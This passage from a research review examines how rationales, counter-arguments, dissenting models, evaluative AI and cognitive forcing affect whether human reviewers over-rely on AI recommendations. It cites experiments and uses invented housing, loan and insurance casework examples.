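Warren and colleagues see this as fairly encouraging, because people with rationales read less evidence without accepting significantly more errors. The rationales in their study quoted the documents and explained how each passage related to the verdict, so a reader could often judge the argument from the quotations. One participant described spotting "errors in the AI's logic" this way. In the housing case, a reviewer who read only the quotations would miss the decisive note, which is on a page that the rationale does not quote.

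The high rate of reading is encouraging, given that most participants in Kim and colleagues' trivia experiment never opened a link. Warren and colleagues think the difference came from putting the documents on the same screen, although their participants may also have taken fact-checking more seriously than trivia. Both documents were short, and the researchers doubt that people would be as alert with longer ones. Participants who chose "do more research" also didn't have to do any, whereas a caseworker would.

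An early trial of the study also hints that the question people have to answer strongly affects how they use the AI. The researchers first asked testers whether each claim was true or false and set no time limit. The testers often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI. To get people to look at the AI's output, the researchers had to add a five-minute limit and ask whether to use its verdict. The second question is much closer to the one an office asks its reviewers.

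### Right decisions with wrong reasons

A reviewer who checks only whether the decision is right can also do harm. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) had 160 people identify the architectural styles of buildings. Some worked without AI, some saw only its advice, and others saw advice with either a correct or an incorrect explanation. The incorrect explanations came with correct advice. People who received them did worse both while they had the AI's help and afterwards, when they identified styles on their own. The researchers call this a misinformation effect, because people had picked up faulty ways of telling the styles apart.

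In the housing office, the model might correctly refuse a claim but give the wrong reason, such as that any money from relatives counts as income. A new caseworker who approves the refusal has made no error that the office would notice. But she may believe the rule and later use it to refuse someone whose sister lent her the rent. An experienced colleague would probably recognise the mistake, so the danger is greatest for reviewers who are learning the job from the rationales.

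According to Fok and Weld, a reviewer who does notice the faulty reason may still wrongly override a correct recommendation, or she may have to assess the case from scratch, so the rationale saves her no time.

### Which parts of casework can a reviewer check?

Most rationales mix statements that a reviewer can check in a minute with others that she can hardly check at all.

| Invented statement in a rationale | What the reviewer would have to do |
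|---|---|
| "The leak occurred on 4 March (page 3)." | Open page 3 |
| "Average income was €2,150 a month." | Redo the sum and find out what each deposit was |
| "No exemption applies." | Go through every exemption and search the file for each |
| "Three other candidates are stronger." | Read their applications too |
| "She is likely to miss payments." | Check the facts behind the forecast, but not the forecast itself |
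| "His account lacks credibility." | Read everything and form her own view |

Checking dates, sums and quotations is most like checking the highlighted path, provided that the rationale includes a page number and the reviewer knows the rules well enough to recognise a mistake. Checking the statement about exemptions is more like working out which exit is nearest, because she has to examine possibilities that the rationale does not mention. To check the comparison of candidates, she has to examine even more of them.

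Rationales help reviewers least with forecasts and judgements of character. Fok and Weld say that evaluating loan applications may have no demonstrably correct answer. In their example, two identical applicants receive the same recommendation, but one repays the loan and the other defaults. No rationale could have helped the reviewer predict which applicant would default. Fok and Weld propose that people rely on the AI in such cases when they expect it to do better than they would. A lender could judge that better from records of how often the model and the loan officers were right about similar borrowers than from a rationale about the current applicant.

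The housing claim falls between these extremes. It looks easy to verify because it depends on a clear rule and a sum, but its rationale has no fault as visible as a path through a wall. If the model also listed the documents it read but did not rely on, a reviewer could find the sister's note with a minute's checking, as long as the list included it.

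## Does it help if the model argues against its own recommendation?

A rationale normally gives reasons only for the recommendation, so a reviewer has to find the reasons against it herself. A language model can also write those in a few seconds. Researchers have tried several versions of this, and the results depend on who makes the counter-argument and whether the reviewer still sees a recommendation.

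### Four designs for one loan file

In an invented example, a self-employed carpenter asks a bank for €15,000 to replace his van. He earned about €3,200 a month last year, except in October and November, when he earned nothing. A hospital letter in the file shows that he had broken his wrist. He also paid his credit card bill late twice in the spring. The model recommends "reject" because his income is unstable. The bank could show its loan officer the case for approval in four ways.

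| Design | What the loan officer sees |
|---|---|
| Two-sided rationale | "Reject", with reasons for it (two months without income, two late payments) and against it (ten normal months, the hospital letter), all from one model |
| Dissenting rationale | "Reject" with the first model's reasons, then "approve" with a second model's reasons |
| Devil's advocate | "Reject" with reasons and, once she agrees, a question: "What would convince you that the gap was temporary?" |
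| Evaluative AI | No recommendation, but evidence for and against both "approve" and "reject" |

A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view whether or not they believe it. The software version responds to the person's view, so if a loan officer leaned towards approving a loan, it would bring up the applicant's late payments. Suh, Alperin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Just Translate, Agitate*, suggest prompts for such a system. One is for a user who disagrees with a prediction, and prompts her to consider whether she has overlooked something that influenced it. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) includes instructions for a model helping a group choose among applicants. The model must name a rival to the group's favourite and give strong reasons for that rival in at most 75 words, without inventing facts or judging which qualities matter most.

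Miller (2023) introduced the term "evaluative AI" in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, which compares two imaginary friends. Bluster always recommends a decision and then defends it. Prudence asks what you propose and gives you evidence for and against it, but never recommends a decision. Miller argues that recommendations make people fixate on one option. A loan officer who gets only evidence makes the decision herself rather than reviewing one, so she has no recommendation to over-rely on, but misleading evidence can still lead her to the wrong decision.

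None of the four designs helps much if every text leaves out the hospital letter.

### A second model that disagrees

In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) compare the reviewer to a judge, who should hear both parties. They recruited 178 people online and asked each to judge whether 20 hotel reviews were real or fake. Paid writers had written the fakes after seeing only the hotels' names and websites. A simple text classifier made a prediction about each review, and its explanations were highlighted words in the review rather than prose.

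One group saw only the prediction. Another also saw the highlighted words that supported it. A third saw all of this plus a second model's opposite prediction, with its supporting words highlighted. A fourth saw a single model's prediction, with the words for and against it in two colours.

People who saw the second model's dissent accepted significantly fewer wrong predictions than people who saw only the supporting words (p < 0.001), and they were not significantly less accurate overall. They also accepted significantly fewer wrong predictions than people who saw words for and against from a single model (p = 0.009). So dissent from another model seems to reduce overreliance more than a list of contrary points from the same model. One plausible reason is that readers assume a model that lists both sides and still predicts "fake" has already taken the contrary points into account. When two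 models disagree, readers have to weigh the points themselves.

Highlighting the words that supported the prediction did not raise overreliance above its level with the prediction alone, so the experiment does not show that dissent undoes the harm of a one-sided rationale. Highlighted words are probably less persuasive than three fluent paragraphs, so the results might differ with prose.

Reingold and colleagues later had 45 people judge the same reviews without AI. They got 61% right, and none of the groups with AI did significantly better or worse. The groups did differ in how often they agreed with the model. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, people without AI scored 0.12 and people who saw one supporting explanation scored 0.34. When a second model dissented, agreement fell back to about the level of people without AI, apparently because the dissent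 cancelled the first model's influence.

Falling back on their own judgement did people no harm in the experiment because the first model was right on only 12 of the 20 reviews. Its usual accuracy was 87%, but the researchers had chosen the 20 from reviews on which the two models disagreed. With a model that is right 87% of the time, people who fall back on their own judgement will make more mistakes. If dissent lowered acceptance of wrong predictions by 15 percentage points and of right ones by 10, the two effects would cancel on the 20 reviews. On 1,000 loan files with 900 correct recommendations, people would reject 90 more correct recommendations and only 15 more wrong ones.

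A bank could reduce this drawback by showing dissent only when a second model actually disagrees. In the hotel test set, the models disagreed on 32 reviews, or 10%. But models often make the same mistakes. The first model got 38 reviews wrong, and the alternative models that Reingold and colleagues trained got only 28% to 40% of those right, so a second opinion would have confirmed most of the mistakes.

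Developers can also produce dissent on demand. Reingold and colleagues retrained models until the models gave the opposite prediction for most of the reviews the team chose, and developers can get a language model to dissent just by instructing it to. But if dissent appears on every file, the officer can no longer use it to identify which files are doubtful.

### Both sides from one model

Palod and colleagues also tested two-sided prose rationales in their experiment with difficult science and mathematics problems. For each rationale, DeepSeek V3 wrote up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might be incorrect. The participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers and earned 25 cents per correct judgement.

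In this table, discernment and d′ follow from the two acceptance rates.

| Shown with the answer | Acceptance when right | Acceptance when wrong | Discernment | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 0.16 |
| One-sided rationale | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 0.44 |
| Two-sided rationale | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 0.54 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 0.57 |
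| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 0.39 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the raw reasoning trace distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones just as well as people who saw the two-sided rationale. This contradicts the paper's claim that only the two-sided rationale "genuinely improves" this ability. Exactly half the answers were wrong, so a group's accuracy is 50% plus half its discernment, and the paper's tests of accuracy are also tests of discernment. Accuracy with the two-sided rationale did not differ significantly from accuracy with the trace (p = .933) or with the one-sided rationale (p = .464).

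The paper also calls the two-sided rationale the only condition in which people accepted more correct answers and rejected more incorrect ones than with the answer alone, but the table shows that they also did both with the summaries and, by a very small margin, with the traces.

There is better support for the narrower claim that people accept fewer wrong answers with a two-sided rationale than with a one-sided one (p = .017). This is the comparison that matters to an office that already shows one-sided rationales. Acceptance of right answers also fell by 6.3 points, but that difference was not significant.

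People were significantly more accurate with the two-sided rationale than with the answer alone in the paper's main statistical model (p = .032). In a simpler comparison in the same appendix, the plausible range for the difference runs from 2.6 points worse to 17.0 points better. People also accepted fewer wrong answers (46.9%, down from 54.2%), but this difference was not significant (p = .156) and works out to seven judgements out of 96. Palod and colleagues compared the two-sided rationale with the other displays in 15 tests and do not mention correcting for multiple comparisons. The results are promising, but a larger experiment could easily change them.

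Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. Those who said they immediately knew the answer judged 80.0% of the model's answers correctly when they saw no rationale and 61.5% when they saw the two-sided one. Accuracy was higher with the two-sided rationale than with no rationale among people who thought they might solve the problem given time (64.0% compared with 47.4%) and among those who could not solve it (56.7% compared with 46.7%).

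The counter-argument may have led knowledgeable people to abandon correct judgements. That would be a problem for offices, because their experienced reviewers are more like the participants who knew the answer than those who didn't. But few participants claimed to know an answer, and the 61.5% could represent as few as 8 judgements out of 13. The participants who claimed to know also differed from group to group, and some may have been wrong about what they knew.

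One other result favours the two-sided rationale. When people found it helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, they judged 64.0% of answers correctly, compared with 50.9% when they did not. With reasoning traces, they judged 55.8% correctly when they found the trace helpful and 66.7% when they did not. Readers of a two-sided rationale may therefore have somewhat more reason to trust their sense that they understood the AI's reasoning.

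### A higher bar for accepting anything

An earlier experiment found a larger effect on wrong answers, but also a clear drawback. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) had 80 people in five groups of 16 check factual claims, some with help from ChatGPT. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, from a collection whose writers had tried to fool fact-checkers. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

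One group read a one-sided explanation that included ChatGPT's verdict, which was right on 78% of the claims. Another group read arguments for and against each claim, with no verdict. When ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, the one-sided group judged 35% of the claims correctly and the two-sided group 56%. When it was right, the one-sided group judged 87% correctly and the two-sided group 73%. Both differences were significant.

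Every claim was either true or false, so these results also show how often people agreed with the verdict, whether or not they saw it. The one-sided group agreed with 87% of right verdicts and 65% of wrong ones, and the two-sided group agreed with 73% and 44%. Discernment, the gap between the two rates, rose from 22 points to 29, but d′ hardly changed, from 0.74 to 0.76. If d′ had stayed at 0.74 while agreement with right verdicts fell to 73%, agreement with wrong ones would have fallen to about 45%. So about 20 points of the 21-point drop in agreement with wrong verdicts came from people agreeing less often in general, and only about one came from people getting better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

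The same calculation for Palod and colleagues' experiment gives a similar but weaker result. Acceptance of wrong answers was 11 points lower with two-sided rationales than with one-sided ones, and about 7 of those points reflect a greater reluctance to accept any answer. In both experiments, then, adding the second side mainly made people accept fewer answers, right or wrong, which is the reverse of the effect one-sided rationales had in earlier studies.

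As in the thousand-file example, whether an office wants that depends on how often its model is right. In Si and colleagues' figures, the one-sided explanation produces more correct answers if the model is right more than 60% of the time, and the two-sided one produces more below that. A bank that considers wrongful refusals much worse than bad loans might want its officers to accept "reject" recommendations less readily and "approve" recommendations more readily.

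The two-sided group also saw no verdict, so the comparison changed two things at once. Some of the effect could come from the missing verdict, which would support evaluative AI rather than two-sided rationales attached to a recommendation.

Si and colleagues read participants' comments to find out how they had chosen between the sides. In 41.8% of cases, participants chose the argument that seemed stronger. In another 26.9%, both texts supported the same answer, even though ChatGPT had been told to argue opposite sides. In one refutation of the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons, ChatGPT wrote that the planet has 14 and called this a contradiction, which a careful reader can reject without knowing anything about Neptune.

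Other wrong arguments were harder to spot. One claim was that Joe Torre, a former manager of the New York Yankees, ranked third in all-time wins among baseball managers. The supporting text repeated that ranking, while the refuting text correctly listed him as fifth. A reader who doesn't know baseball history can tell from the disagreement that the ranking is worth checking, but needs another source to check it.

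A third group in the experiment saw only ten Wikipedia passages per claim, with no text from ChatGPT. They judged 79% of claims correctly where ChatGPT's verdict was right and 54% where it was wrong. The two-sided arguments had no significant advantage over the passages. Reading the passages took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with one minute for the one-sided explanation.

### A devil's advocate in the room

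Committees make many important decisions, and a counter-argument serves a different purpose there because members influence one another as well as following the AI. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues tested a devil's advocate based on a language model in groups deciding how far to follow another AI's recommendations. According to Suh and colleagues, the groups considered it a useful collaborator in developing appropriate trust. This finding describes how the groups saw the tool and does not show that it improved their decisions. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) describes a similar devil's advocate in group risk prediction as able to improve decisions "under the right conditions", by getting teams to examine information more carefully.

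*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* cites research in which people playing devil's advocate struggled to argue for things they did not believe and made superficial points. Unlike a person, software can also contradict the head of the lending department without risking a career.

That second advantage may matter most to junior staff. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) put a devil's advocate into group discussions where some participants had a junior role. One junior participant said it made them feel less alone in disagreeing. But the effect on decisions was subtle, and another junior participant thought that if the outcome was the same either way, it was better to save the energy and decide without AI.

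A loan officer who reviews files alone has no group to disagree with, so for her a devil's advocate is mainly a series of extra questions. These probably help more when they point to something in the file. "Have you considered the hospital letter on page 6?" is more useful than "Are you sure his income is unstable?", which would just have her repeat the work.

### Evidence without a recommendation

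The most favourable results are for evaluative AI, which shows people evidence for and against each option. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared it experimentally with giving a recommendation and with giving an explanation but no recommendation. People using evaluative AI made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people in either comparison group. Their underreliance was slightly higher than that of people given a recommendation.

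Their system calculated the evidence with a statistical measure called the weight of evidence, rather than leaving a language model to argue each side. For a fact e and a hypothesis h, such as "this borrower will default", the weight is

weight of evidence = log( P(e | h) / P(e | not h) )

A fact's weight is positive if the fact is more common when the hypothesis is true, and negative if it is less common. Suppose 12% of borrowers who default had two late payments in the year before the loan, compared with 4% of those who repay. The ratio is 3, and the weight is its natural logarithm, about 1.1, so the late payments count towards default. Suppose also that 40% of defaulters and 80% of repayers had at least ten months of normal income. That ratio is 0.5 and the weight is about −0.7. If the two facts are independent, the weights add up to 0.4, which slightly favours default.

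With these invented figures, if only 5% of the bank's borrowers default, the evidence raises the carpenter's risk of default to about 7%. The late payments outweigh the steady income, but he is still very likely to repay. An officer who saw only one paragraph for each side might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the decision was close.

Weights have to be calculated from data about past cases, which a bank may have for late payments but is unlikely to have for broken wrists. They also suit measurable features better than documents. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool of this kind for skin images that shows users the evidence for and against each possible cancer diagnosis. A language model could list the evidence on each side from the hospital letter, but the two lists would again be prose, and their length or tone might not match the strength of the evidence.

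People like the idea but may like using it less. When Miller described Bluster and Prudence to an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) cautions that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation. Suh and colleagues cite an experiment in which users least liked the designs that best reduced overreliance.

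Miller considers evaluative AI more suitable when the stakes are medium or high, a human is accountable, and decisions are infrequent enough to leave time for exploring the options. Decisions about mortgages for unusual properties might qualify. An office where each caseworker closes 40 files a day meets the first two conditions but doesn't leave enough time to explore the options.

### False balance and missing evidence

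Two-sided texts risk false balance, giving both sides equal space when the evidence strongly favours one. Palod and colleagues limited each side to 250 words. In an example from their paper, the answer to a calculus problem was correct, so the counter-argument listed only hypothetical mistakes, such as mishandling a substitution or getting −1 instead of 1 in a later step. Readers who can do calculus will see that this is padding, but others may take it for serious doubt.

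People in this experiment accepted 67.7% of right answers with the two-sided rationale, somewhat more than with no rationale, so false balance did not reduce every judgement to chance. The 14-point drop on correctly judged claims in Si and colleagues' experiment is more worrying, as is the low accuracy of Palod and colleagues' most confident participants. The amount of text may also affect people regardless of its content, since a few participants in Reingold and colleagues' dissent group said they had followed the prediction with more highlighted words.

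A bank could ask the model to cite a page in the file for each counter-argument and to write "no serious counter-argument found" when it has none. This would remove the padding. But a model that overlooked the hospital letter would write the same sentence, and the officer would then be less likely to look for the letter herself.

A counter-argument can therefore be weak for two reasons. The recommendation may be right, as when ChatGPT could not refute a true claim, and in that case the weakness helps the reader. But the model may also have missed the decisive document, in which case the weak counter-argument makes a wrong recommendation look tested. The officer can't tell which reason applies without opening the file. Weakness may also become a less useful sign that a recommendation is right if better models learn to argue fluently for either side.

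A second model helps if it detects problems that the first misses, but Reingold and colleagues' finding about shared errors suggests that it often won't. A bank could try to make the second model more independent by giving it the complete file without the first model's rationale, and could also use a model from another developer. None of the experiments in this section tested whether these steps lead to better dissent.

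Counter-arguments also take time to read. If each one takes two minutes to read and consider, an officer with 40 files a day spends 80 minutes on them. That could be worthwhile, but she could also use the time to read documents, which helped participants in Si and colleagues' study at least as much as counter-arguments did.

Nobody in the three experiments above judged more than 20 cases, so the experiments cannot show how reviewers behave after months of use. An officer who finds that most counter-arguments describe remote possibilities will probably, and reasonably, learn to skip them. Showing counter-arguments only when two models disagree should make them rarer and more worth reading. Suh and colleagues also suggest having users defend their decision against a counter-argument before they finalise it. They have not tested this, and an officer in a hurry could paste in the model's own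 reasons.

### What would show that it works in casework?

The evidence so far comes mainly from people with no professional experience of the task. A convincing trial would give loan officers or caseworkers real files with a known correct decision. For loans, the bank's written lending rules would be a better test of correctness than whether the borrower later defaulted, because identical borrowers can turn out differently.

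The trial would have to compare the two-sided rationale with a one-sided one and with two other conditions. Much of the two-sided rationale's effect so far has been to make people accept fewer recommendations, right or wrong, so one group should see the one-sided rationale with a plain warning that the model is often wrong. If the warning worked equally well, the bank could do without the second text. Another group should get no rationale and have the extra minutes to read the file. The two-sided version would be worth using if officers accepted fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting many more right ones, in other words if d′ rose.

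The trial should include some errors that every available model makes and some that depend on a document neither side mentions. Without them, the method would look better than it is.

A trial would also need many more errors than the experiments had. Palod and colleagues observed a fall in acceptance of wrong recommendations from 58% to 47%. If that is the true effect, the usual formula gives about 320 wrong recommendations per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. The trial would need more if some officers are much more careful than others. If the model errs on one file in 20, 320 errors would require 6,400 ordinary files per group, so the researchers would probably have to plant errors. They should spread the planted errors over several months and compare the last month with the first to see whether officers are still reading the counter-arguments.

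## Which changes to the review procedure lead to real scrutiny?

An office can also change when the reviewer sees the rationale, without changing its text. In the housing office, the caseworker reads "reject" and three tidy paragraphs before she opens any documents. The city could instead have her assess the claim first, make her wait for the model's output, or show it only if she asks.

Researchers call such procedures cognitive forcing. The term comes from medicine, where examples include checklists, diagnostic time-outs and asking a doctor to rule out an alternative diagnosis. The theory is that people make most decisions by quick rules of thumb, such as "the model is usually right", and analyse a case only when something interrupts the habit.

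### Decide first, wait or ask

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three kinds of cognitive forcing with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. It also listed replacements, with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and similarity in flavour.

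Some participants saw the AI's output immediately. Others had to choose for themselves before seeing it and could then change their answer, had to wait 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its output immediately made the same mistake 64% of the time, compared with 48% under cognitive forcing. Forcing also raised how often people found the right ingredient, from 8% to 27%. But people who had no AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. For the complete decision, including the replacement, forcing reduced overreliance only slightly, and the reduction was not significant. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first to a 30-second wait.

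Across all the meals, forcing hardly changed how often people found the right ingredient (57%, compared with 56% without it). These figures imply that people accepted roughly 67% of the AI's correct choices under forcing and 72% without it, and that discernment rose from about 8 points to 19. Two-sided arguments worked less well in Si and colleagues' study, where they mostly made people accept less advice, whether right or wrong. But the gain from forcing on wrong advice and the loss on right advice would cancel out if the AI were right about 80% of the time. With a more accurate model, the same forcing would lower the number of correct answers.

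Buçinca and colleagues also compared participants by need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much a person enjoys mental effort. On the complete decision, only people who scored high on this trait did significantly better under cognitive forcing when the AI was wrong. The groups differed less on the first step, where forcing increased how often high scorers found the right ingredient by 21 percentage points and low scorers by 17.

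The paper's abstract states that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. This claim rests mainly on correlations, since people who trusted and liked the system less tended to do better when it was wrong. On average, people found the forcing designs more complex but did not trust or like them significantly less. High scorers did trust and like the forcing designs less, although they gained the most from them. An office that chose its procedure by asking its keenest reviewers what they preferred might therefore drop one that was helping them.

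### Doctors who decided first

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of deciding before seeing the AI's answer, with participants closer to real reviewers. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI also classified each recording in one word, without giving reasons. Half of the participants saw the AI's classification before they answered, while the other half answered first, then saw it and could revise their answer.

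The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy in steps, from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the next and 0% on the last.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer made no overall difference to accuracy. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, the doctors who decided first got 52% of their final answers right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Since there were only two possible answers, the first group accepted 48% of the AI's wrong answers and the second group 35%.

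Tiredness probably doesn't explain the result, because the doctors who answered before seeing the AI's answer did not give significantly worse first answers over the four blocks. Their final answers did get worse, because they gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's. They also became less confident in their first answers, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the doctors doubted themselves rather than the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable.

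Given what the researchers had told them, the doctors' behaviour was not unreasonable. Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of recordings, the AI is right about 96%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right in

0.96 × 0.20 / (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80) ≈ 86%

of cases. A doctor who believes the 96% figure should usually give way, however carefully she listened first. She can do better only if she has a specific reason to think that the AI is wrong this time, and a single word gives her nothing to examine. The housing caseworker would be in a stronger position if she had found the sister's note before she saw "reject", because the note shows exactly what the model got wrong.

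The evidence that deciding first did not help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. The harm appeared in one block of ten recordings, with 24 people in each group, and in that block the researchers had also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a similar failure in another field, in an experiment with 373 people on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing procedures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, and they did especially little for people with a low need for cognition.

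### A warning, some highlighting or a hint

With a language model, an office can interrupt reviewers by changing how the advice reads as well as when it appears. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared three interruptions of this kind in a study of 400 people. Each participant answered two difficult LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, first alone and then again after seeing GPT-4o's advice.

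One group saw the advice and its explanation unchanged. A second also saw a one-sentence reminder to verify the information because the model might lack context. A third saw red or pink highlighting on words for which the model's confidence was lower. A fourth saw an argument that supported the model's answer without stating it, so readers had to work the answer out.

The table gives the results for the LSAT questions, counting only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the model's.

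| Change to the advice | Acceptance when right | Acceptance when wrong | Discernment | Time spent on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 56% | 10 points | Shortest |
| Warning sentence | 71% | 44% | 27 points | Close to unchanged advice |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points | Longer |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 21 points | Longest |

Deciding first was evidently not enough, because people who had committed to a different answer still switched to the model's wrong one more than half the time when they saw the unchanged advice.

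Highlighting and leaving the answer unstated both lowered overreliance significantly. They also seem to have made people accept less of the correct advice (underreliance), but this change was not significant for the LSAT questions. It was clearer in the jar task. When the model's estimate was better than their own, 91% of people who saw the unchanged advice moved at least slightly towards the estimate, compared with 67% of those who had to finish the calculation themselves. Having to finish the calculation also nearly doubled the relative time people spent on the advice.

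The warning sentence worked best on the LSAT questions and added almost no time. Bo and colleagues say it reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Their combined measure, the ratio of the two acceptance rates, improved significantly (p = .04), but the drop in acceptance of wrong advice only reached p = .05, and the rise in acceptance of right advice was well within chance. The comparison also used only two LSAT questions. In the jar task, the warning made people less likely to adopt a bad estimate completely, but it did not significantly improve the ratio.

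A warning is still worth including in any trial because it takes little effort to add. Bo and colleagues doubt that it would keep working, since people learn to ignore a warning that appears every time. Their participants saw it four times, while a caseworker with 40 files a day would see it 200 times a week.

None of the changes significantly improved participants' final accuracy. On the LSAT questions, participants' confidence also rose more when they chose wrongly between their own answer and the model's than when they chose correctly. An office therefore can't rely on reviewers to catch mistakes by flagging the decisions they are least sure of.

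### Saying "I'm not sure"

A model can also express doubt in words. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), readers relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". Most changes to a review procedure have a far smaller effect. Steyvers et al. and Sun et al. also found that stated certainty influences readers.

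Small differences in wording also seem to matter. Reliance was 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". Yet a model could use either phrase, or "pretty sure", for the same degree of doubt. All of these percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. An office that wants to use such phrases should still keep to a short, fixed list and match each one to a measured error rate.

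When a model expresses uncertainty in words, reviewers can focus on the files it flags and spend less effort on the rest, which is useful if it flags the right files. But the housing model registered no uncertainty about the €1,200, so it would have written "reject" in its most confident wording. Displaying uncertainty also does not ensure that reviewers act on it. In one of their designs without cognitive forcing, Buçinca and colleagues displayed the AI's percentage confidence whenever it was uncertain, and participants did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation.

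### When research confirms the mistake

An obvious remedy is to have reviewers take time to look things up. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confirmation Bias* with 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom. Over several weeks, each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first gave the probability that each answer was right. They then saw GPT-4's answer and argument, which they knew to be correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave new probabilities. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave their final probabilities.

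After about 16 hours of this research each, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers than before, including the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less when the model was wrong, so the research had some value. But they ended with about 74% of the questions right, and they would have got 75% by accepting every answer the model gave.

The participants' comments help explain this. One wrote that nothing "specifically disputed" the model's answer and concluded that the model must be right. People who don't know the field often miss the decisive objection, and finding none feels like confirmation. The caseworker could likewise check the rule, the deposits and the sum in the housing file, find that they all match the rationale, and become more confident in the refusal without reaching the last page.

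Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. The questions did not improve results overall, and they made results worse in the first of two waves of participants. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so someone could work through the list and feel thorough while looking in the wrong places.

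Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people who talked with a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. The chance to question the chatbot's claims may not explain this result. On factual questions, people who got the right answer had sent fewer messages on average than people who got the wrong one (4.5 compared with 5.6). Harder questions may lead to longer conversations, but Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the chatbot. This strategy outperforms both the person and the chatbot while each can answer questions the other can't, but it stops working once the model can answer nearly every question the reviewer can.

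GPT-4 is an old model, and trained caseworkers might do better than the participants, who were not experts in most of the fields. The experiment still suggests that extra time is not enough if the reviewer starts from the model's answer and doesn't know what would refute it.

### The model as the reviewer's critic

An office could also have the person write the reasons and the model comment on them. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared this with ordinary recommendations. They had 21 people, most of them experienced investors, build a portfolio of investment funds for a fictional client. With one assistant, participants clicked a button and GPT-4o recommended funds. With the other, they wrote down what they planned to buy or sell and why, and GPT-4o returned their text with its feedback inserted in bold.

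| | Model recommends | Model comments on the person's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Funds opened, out of 31 | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Participants confident in their decision | 86% | 67% |
| Participants satisfied once they saw the outcome | 43% | 67% |

People who wrote their own reasons looked at more of the evidence, as a manager would want a reviewer to do, but they took twice as long and spent about half of that time writing. They were also less confident, which may be healthy. With recommendations, 45% of people's trades were ones the model had suggested. With feedback, 23% of their trades departed from their original plan, so the comments changed some decisions. Participants split evenly on which assistant they preferred.

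The study was small, and the researchers did not test the differences for significance. It also included no wrong recommendations, so it can't show whether people who write first make fewer errors. In the housing office, the model might generate a comment that the caseworker had left a €1,200 deposit out of the income. She could dismiss the comment in seconds if she had recorded that the money was a loan and where the note was, but if she had missed the deposit, she would probably accept the comment and refuse the claim.

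### Withholding, delaying or offering the rationale

The simplest change is to show reviewers the recommendation without the rationale. Experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Mishra and colleagues suggest that this makes reviewers slightly less willing to accept any recommendation, right or wrong. In the MIT Solve competition, the rationale raised compliance only with rejections on subjective criteria, so an office probably loses least by withholding it when the recommendation is to reject on such criteria, for example because a claimant "lacks credibility".

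Withholding a rationale does more harm when it contains facts and page numbers. In the leak claim, a reviewer who saw only "reject" would have to find the plumber's report herself and might not bother. An insurer could show the page references without the argument. This compromise is only a guess, because holding back part of an explanation does not always help. *AI Watchdog* cites work in which partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but less than complete solutions did.

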